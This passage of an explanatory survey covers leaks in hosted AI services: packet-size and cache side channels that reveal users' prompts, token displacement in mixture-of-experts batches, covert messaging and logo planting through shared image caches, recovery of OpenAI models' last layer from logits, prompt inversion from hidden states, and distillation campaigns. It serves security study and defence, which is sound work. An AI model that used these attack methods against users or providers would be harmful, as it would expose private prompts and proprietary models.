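Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users. Gu and colleagues expect this to lose little reuse, because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), however, cites data in which up to 30% of reuse occurred across users, so the loss depends on the service. *Mirage* (2026) describes a compromise called SafeKV, which shares only text that a detector classifies as harmless, so privacy depends on the detector. A provider can also delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. This still saves computation, but customers lose the speed. At least five providers changed their caching or documentation after Gu and colleagues contacted them.

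### Predictable phrases arrive in larger packets

Speculative decoding makes generation two to five times faster. A small model, or a store of earlier text, proposes several next tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts the tokens before the first mistake, and the server sends them together. A stock phrase might go out four tokens at a time and an unusual name one at a time. Padding every token to the same length does not hide this pattern, because four padded tokens still take four times as much space as one.

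In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3 8B with a speculative decoding method called EAGLE on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Their observer knew that the user would ask one of 50 medical questions and had recorded the traffic for each question 30 times. A classifier identified the question from packet sizes 77.6% of the time at a temperature of 0.3. Higher temperatures make the model's replies more varied, and at 1.0 accuracy fell to 24.0%, well above the 2% expected from guessing. Accuracy from packet timing was much lower, at 14.4% with the lower temperature and 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server.

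The attack depends heavily on knowing the exact questions. In local tests of three other speculative methods, the researchers trained the classifier on the original questions and tested it on paraphrases. Its accuracy was at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST.

The defences were tested on the same three methods. Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but made the content of the packets 230 times as large. Random padding of up to 48 bytes made it five to nine times as large and brought accuracy close to guessing for LADE and BiLD, but accuracy for REST was still 27%. Combining the output of 20 steps lowered accuracy from 65% to 9.2% for LADE, from 49.2% to 11.2% for BiLD and from 100% to 52% for REST. The user then waits about 20 times as long between pieces of text. A provider can also turn speculation off and keep the same model, but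 replies are then slower.

### Strangers in the same batch

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token. Servers usually handle many requests in one batch. If each expert has room for only some of the batch's tokens, one user's tokens can displace another's.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, examined expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the K tokens with the highest router scores:

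K = B·L·γ/N

Here B is the number of requests, L their length in tokens, N the number of experts, and γ the average number of experts per token. With four requests of eight tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert takes 4 of the 32 tokens. An expert doesn't process the token it ranks fifth, although that token might have ranked first in a batch without other users' requests.

The attacker fills most of an expert's slots and submits a guess at the next token of the victim's prompt. If the guess is right, the guessed token and the victim's token have the same score, and their order in the batch decides which one gets the last slot. Reversing the order then changes the attacker's own output, which confirms the guess.

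The researchers tried this on the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model they had set to use expert-choice routing. They recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using an average of about 100 queries per character. But the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could have the victim's text processed repeatedly alongside new guesses. The guesses covered only 26 letters and the space, and the researchers rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely. The experiment shows that the leak exists, but nobody has demonstrated it on a commercial service.

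*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that tokens can be displaced whenever an expert's capacity is smaller than the number of tokens in the batch. An operator could enlarge the capacity, but this would use more memory and computing. With expert-choice routing, a larger capacity would also send more tokens to each expert and could change the model's answers. Keeping customers in separate batches avoids interference between them, but uses the hardware less efficiently.

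An observer with access to the hardware may be able to infer what a user wrote even without a shared batch. *MoEcho* (2025) found that questions about different illnesses put measurably different loads on the experts of a DeepSeek model. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls a machine running part of a model could decode a user's text from the record of which experts processed it.

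### Half-finished images shared among users

Some image services save computation by reusing partly denoised images. The software compares a new prompt with stored ones and, if one is similar enough, continues from its partly denoised image. The early denoising steps determine the layout, so the new image keeps much of the old one's composition.

Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a copy of NIRVANA, Adobe's approximate caching system, and ran it with FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Skipping 3 of 30 steps saved 0.92 seconds with FLUX and 0.48 with Stable Diffusion 3, differences large enough to detect from over 600 kilometres away. They attacked only their own copy, using the access an ordinary customer would have.

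In one experiment, two customers exchanged secret messages through the cache. The sender stored pictures for prompts with rare words, and the receiver checked which were cached. With FLUX, the receiver read 97.8% of the bits correctly, and entries could remain in the cache for up to 44 hours.

Another experiment reconstructed strangers' prompts, using a median of 4,385 probing prompts for each one. The reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.81 to the originals, where 1 is identical. This was only a modest improvement on simple probing, which reached about 0.67. The attack recovered only 13% to 18% of named people, places and other entities, so it reveals a prompt's general content and style better than its private details.

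The researchers also put company logos into other people's pictures. They stored images with logos under prompts similar to those they had stolen, then simulated a million requests from real users. With FLUX, 3,646 requests reused a planted image, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed a logo. A language model's KV cache can expose a prompt but gives an attacker no similar way to alter the reply, because reusing the cache for an identical opening does not change what the model computes.

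Delaying fast replies would not solve the problem, because an attacker can also recognise reuse from similar layouts. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several suitable stored images, filtering out logos and blocking customers who send large numbers of prompts, but they did not test these measures. A separate cache for each customer would stop all three attacks between accounts, though one customer's prompts may match too rarely to save much.

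### What a provider can change without a new model

Most of these leaks come from the serving software, and a provider can remove them while keeping the same weights:

| Leak | Part that belongs to the model | Change to the serving software | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing | Replies to different questions differ | Send the whole reply at once, padded to a fixed size | Waiting and bandwidth |
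| Shared KV cache | Earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, so openings can be reused | Give each user a separate cache | Repeated computation |
| Speculative decoding | Some text is easier to predict | Turn speculation off | Slower replies |
| Mixture-of-experts batching | Experts with limited capacity | Keep users in separate batches | Less efficient hardware use |
| Reused images | Early steps determine the layout | Stop sharing half-finished images | More denoising steps |

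If a service turns off streaming but doesn't pad its replies, an observer can still see each reply's total length and duration. McDonald and Bar Or cite Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), who found that the number of tokens in a translation can reveal its target language. To hide length and duration too, the service would have to make short replies as large and as slow as long ones.

Customers can rarely tell which of these choices a provider has made. They can request replies without streaming or use a VPN, which hides the traffic from the local network but not from everyone beyond it. Gu and colleagues want providers to publish their policies on shared caches, and the researchers' audit lets outsiders check for such caches. The most demanding version of a test cost less than $9 on the chat services they examined.

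## Recovering a layer of a commercial model from its outputs

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its weights secret, and often its size too. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a paying customer could compute the last layer of some OpenAI models from the numbers the API returned. This attack exposed part of the model, unlike traffic and cache leaks, which expose what users write. It cost less than $20 for the two smallest models.

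### Five tokens and a hidden size of two

In its last step, a transformer multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W to get the logits. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so there are many more logits than entries in h. In Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 logits, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

An invented model with five tokens and a hidden size of two shows what follows from this. The table gives its matrix and its logits for four prompts:

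| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (1, −1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, 0) | Prompt 4, h = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| E | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the logits, which form a matrix with one column per prompt. Column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2, and column 4 is twice column 1 minus column 2. Only two of the four columns are independent, so the matrix has rank two, which is the hidden size. More prompts would not raise the rank, because every output is a combination of the two columns of W.

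The attacker can also use the logits for prompts 1 and 2 as a substitute for W. Together they equal W·G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The attacker does not know G, and in this toy model no further query would reveal it, because

W·h = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h)

A model with the matrix W·G and the hidden vector G⁻¹·h would give exactly the same logits. For prompt 4, G⁻¹·h is (2, −1), and these are also the weights that express its logits as a weighted sum of the logits for prompts 1 and 2.

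In a real model, rounding errors make every output slightly independent of the others, so Carlini and colleagues computed singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The estimates were about this accurate for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768. The estimate was 757 because the model effectively used only that many directions at the precision of the test.

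### From log-probabilities to OpenAI's last layer

OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, rather than their logits, and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A large bias brings an unlikely token into the top five. In the first section's example, "on" had a logit of 3, "down" 2 and "quickly" 0. With a bias of 5 on "quickly", the log-probabilities are −0.17 for "quickly" and −2.17 for "on". Subtracting the bias from the difference of 2 gives −3, so the original logit of "quickly" was 3 below that of "on".

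The comparison token takes up one of the five places, so each query reveals four new logits. Recovering a complete output over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the hidden size.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

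| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes but asked the team not to publish the last two. The team recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage. After allowing for the unknown factor G, the typical error was at most 0.0007 per weight. For comparison, randomly initialised weights were off by about 0.02 in tests on open models. The team then deleted the data.

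Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, and did publish an estimate of the hidden size of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. The guess may be right, but babbage-002's hidden size of 1,536 is not a power of two. Their further guess of about 7 billion active parameters is less certain, since it assumes the model has typical proportions.

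Carlini's team writes in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that they had known the method since 2020 but saw a use for it only in October 2023. They notified providers that December. Google changed its interface after 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities. The restriction makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never let customers set a bias, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack.

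Removing the bias option would stop the attack, but customers use it to block or encourage particular words. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still let them block words. A partial defense may also weaken over time. Finlayson and colleagues point out that once somebody has mapped a model's output space and shared the result, others can calculate a complete output from only as many logits as the hidden size. In the toy model, the logits of A and B are enough to calculate the other three.

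The architecture confines the outputs to a low-dimensional space, and the serving software determines whether a customer can see enough of the outputs to measure that space. A developer could remove this constraint by putting a non-linear step and a wider layer before the logits, but this would make the model more expensive to run.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

Only one matrix multiplication separates the hidden vector from the logits. Every earlier layer reaches the output through non-linear steps, which break the rank argument. For example, if a layer turns a single number u into the pair (u, u²), then u = 1 and u = 2 give (1, 1) and (2, 4). Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two even though the input is a single number. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

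An attacker can, in principle, recover somewhat more of the last layer. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before multiplying it by W, so the vector lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipsoid, and anyone who finds the ellipsoid can narrow G down to a rotation or reflection. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did this in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* for a model with a hidden size of 64. Their calculation time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so a size of 4,096 would take 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times as long.

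Finlayson and colleagues use this difficulty to authenticate a model's outputs. An auditor who knows the ellipse can check whether a set of log-probabilities came from a particular model, and an outsider would struggle to fake them. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) objects that Finlayson and colleagues have shown only that the ellipse is hard to recover. Whether someone could fake an output without recovering the ellipse is still an open question.

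### From hidden states back to the prompt

A hidden vector depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so it could also expose what a user wrote. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) claims that different prompts almost never give a transformer the same hidden vector at the last token. If this is right, that vector determines the whole prompt.

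The result concerns the thousands of numbers from which the model calculates its next token, and these can differ even when two questions get the same answer. A commentary with the same title, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, calls the title misleading or deliberately provocative because thousands of different questions get the answer "yes".

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden vectors as a function of the model's weights. It assumes that all the model's components are analytic, a strong form of smoothness that softmax and most modern activation functions have. The squared distance is then analytic too, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For example, if a model has a single weight θ and the two prompts have hidden values θ and θ², the squared distance is (θ − θ²)². This is zero only at θ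 = 0 and θ = 1, and a randomly drawn θ has probability zero of equaling either value.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that for any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives them different representations, so the distance between those representations cannot be zero for all weights. They also prove that a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, cannot move randomly initialised weights into the set where the distance is zero. The vocabulary and the prompt length must be finite. A developer could still create a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

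Researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts across six models and found no two hidden vectors closer than 10⁻⁶, their threshold for a collision. They then took ten prompts whose vectors were unusually close and tried every possible next token. This gave 343 billion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. According to the commentary, this is a sanity check at most, because the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and nobody can test all prompts.

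A program called SIPIT recovers prompts exactly, given the model's weights and the hidden vector at every position in some layer. The causal mask makes the first vector depend only on the first token, so the program tries tokens until one produces that vector, then moves on to the next position. For a ten-token prompt and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 1.3 million trials, compared with about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of that length. A search guided by gradients needs far fewer trials. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Recovery also worked on 50 shorter prompts with two larger models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits.

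The strongest objection is that the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, and the rounding matters less for text that people write. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes transformers as non-invertible in the strict sense but invertible if the inputs are suitably restricted.

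*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested rounding the hidden vectors themselves. It reports no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits, but the hardest pairs of prompts became more difficult to tell apart as rounding got coarser and contexts got longer.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the complete list of next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding. An interface that revealed all of them could therefore expose both the last layer and the prompt, including any hidden developer instructions. Researchers have trained models that often reconstruct prompts from such probabilities, though usually approximately.

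Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that companies should protect stored hidden states as carefully as the users' text. I think this is right for the states at every position, because SIPIT can turn them back into text. The conclusion is less certain for a single vector from a long prompt, because nobody has an efficient method for recovering the exact prompt from one.

### Copying a model by training on its answers

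Someone who wants a working copy of a model can use distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation doesn't require access to probabilities or a particular structure in the last layer. It produces a complete model that performs similarly on the tasks it was trained to copy, whereas Carlini and colleagues obtained nearly exact weights for one layer, which is of little use by itself. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

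In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude. Anthropic identified the developers through IP addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

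OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI described a shift from collecting models' written reasoning to longer processes that also generate, clean and rank training data.

The accusations grew in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a press report, puts a single campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming six companies and describing distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. China rejects the claims, according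 to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

The exchange counts come from companies with a commercial interest in the dispute. They measure how heavily a model was queried, which is a poor guide to how much a rival model improved. Computer Weekly adds that the US developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

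Anthropic looks for suspicious request patterns and coordinated accounts, and checks the identity of some customers more strictly. These measures cannot stop a competitor from buying records of legitimate customers' conversations, a method that Tom's Hardware describes as already in use. A provider can restrict log-probabilities without much harm to most customers, but it cannot restrict the answers in the same way, because customers pay for them.

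### Why finished pictures do not reveal the last layer

A hosted image model normally returns only a finished picture. Before the picture is returned, the denoiser's output passes through many more non-linear denoising steps and then the decoder. The service also rounds the pixel values and often compresses the file. An attacker therefore learns nothing clear about any one matrix in the model from the rank of a stack of pictures.

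A diffusion service would not reveal its model's hidden size in the same way, even if it returned the denoiser's raw noise estimates. The rank argument works for language models because the last layer turns a short vector into a much longer one. In the diffusion transformer described in the first section, each patch covers 2 by 2 latent positions with 4 numbers at each, so the last layer turns a long hidden vector into 16 noise values per patch. The rank of those outputs cannot exceed 16, whatever the hidden size. A competitor can still distill the model by training another image model on prompts and finished pictures, because distillation does not depend on the rank of the outputs.
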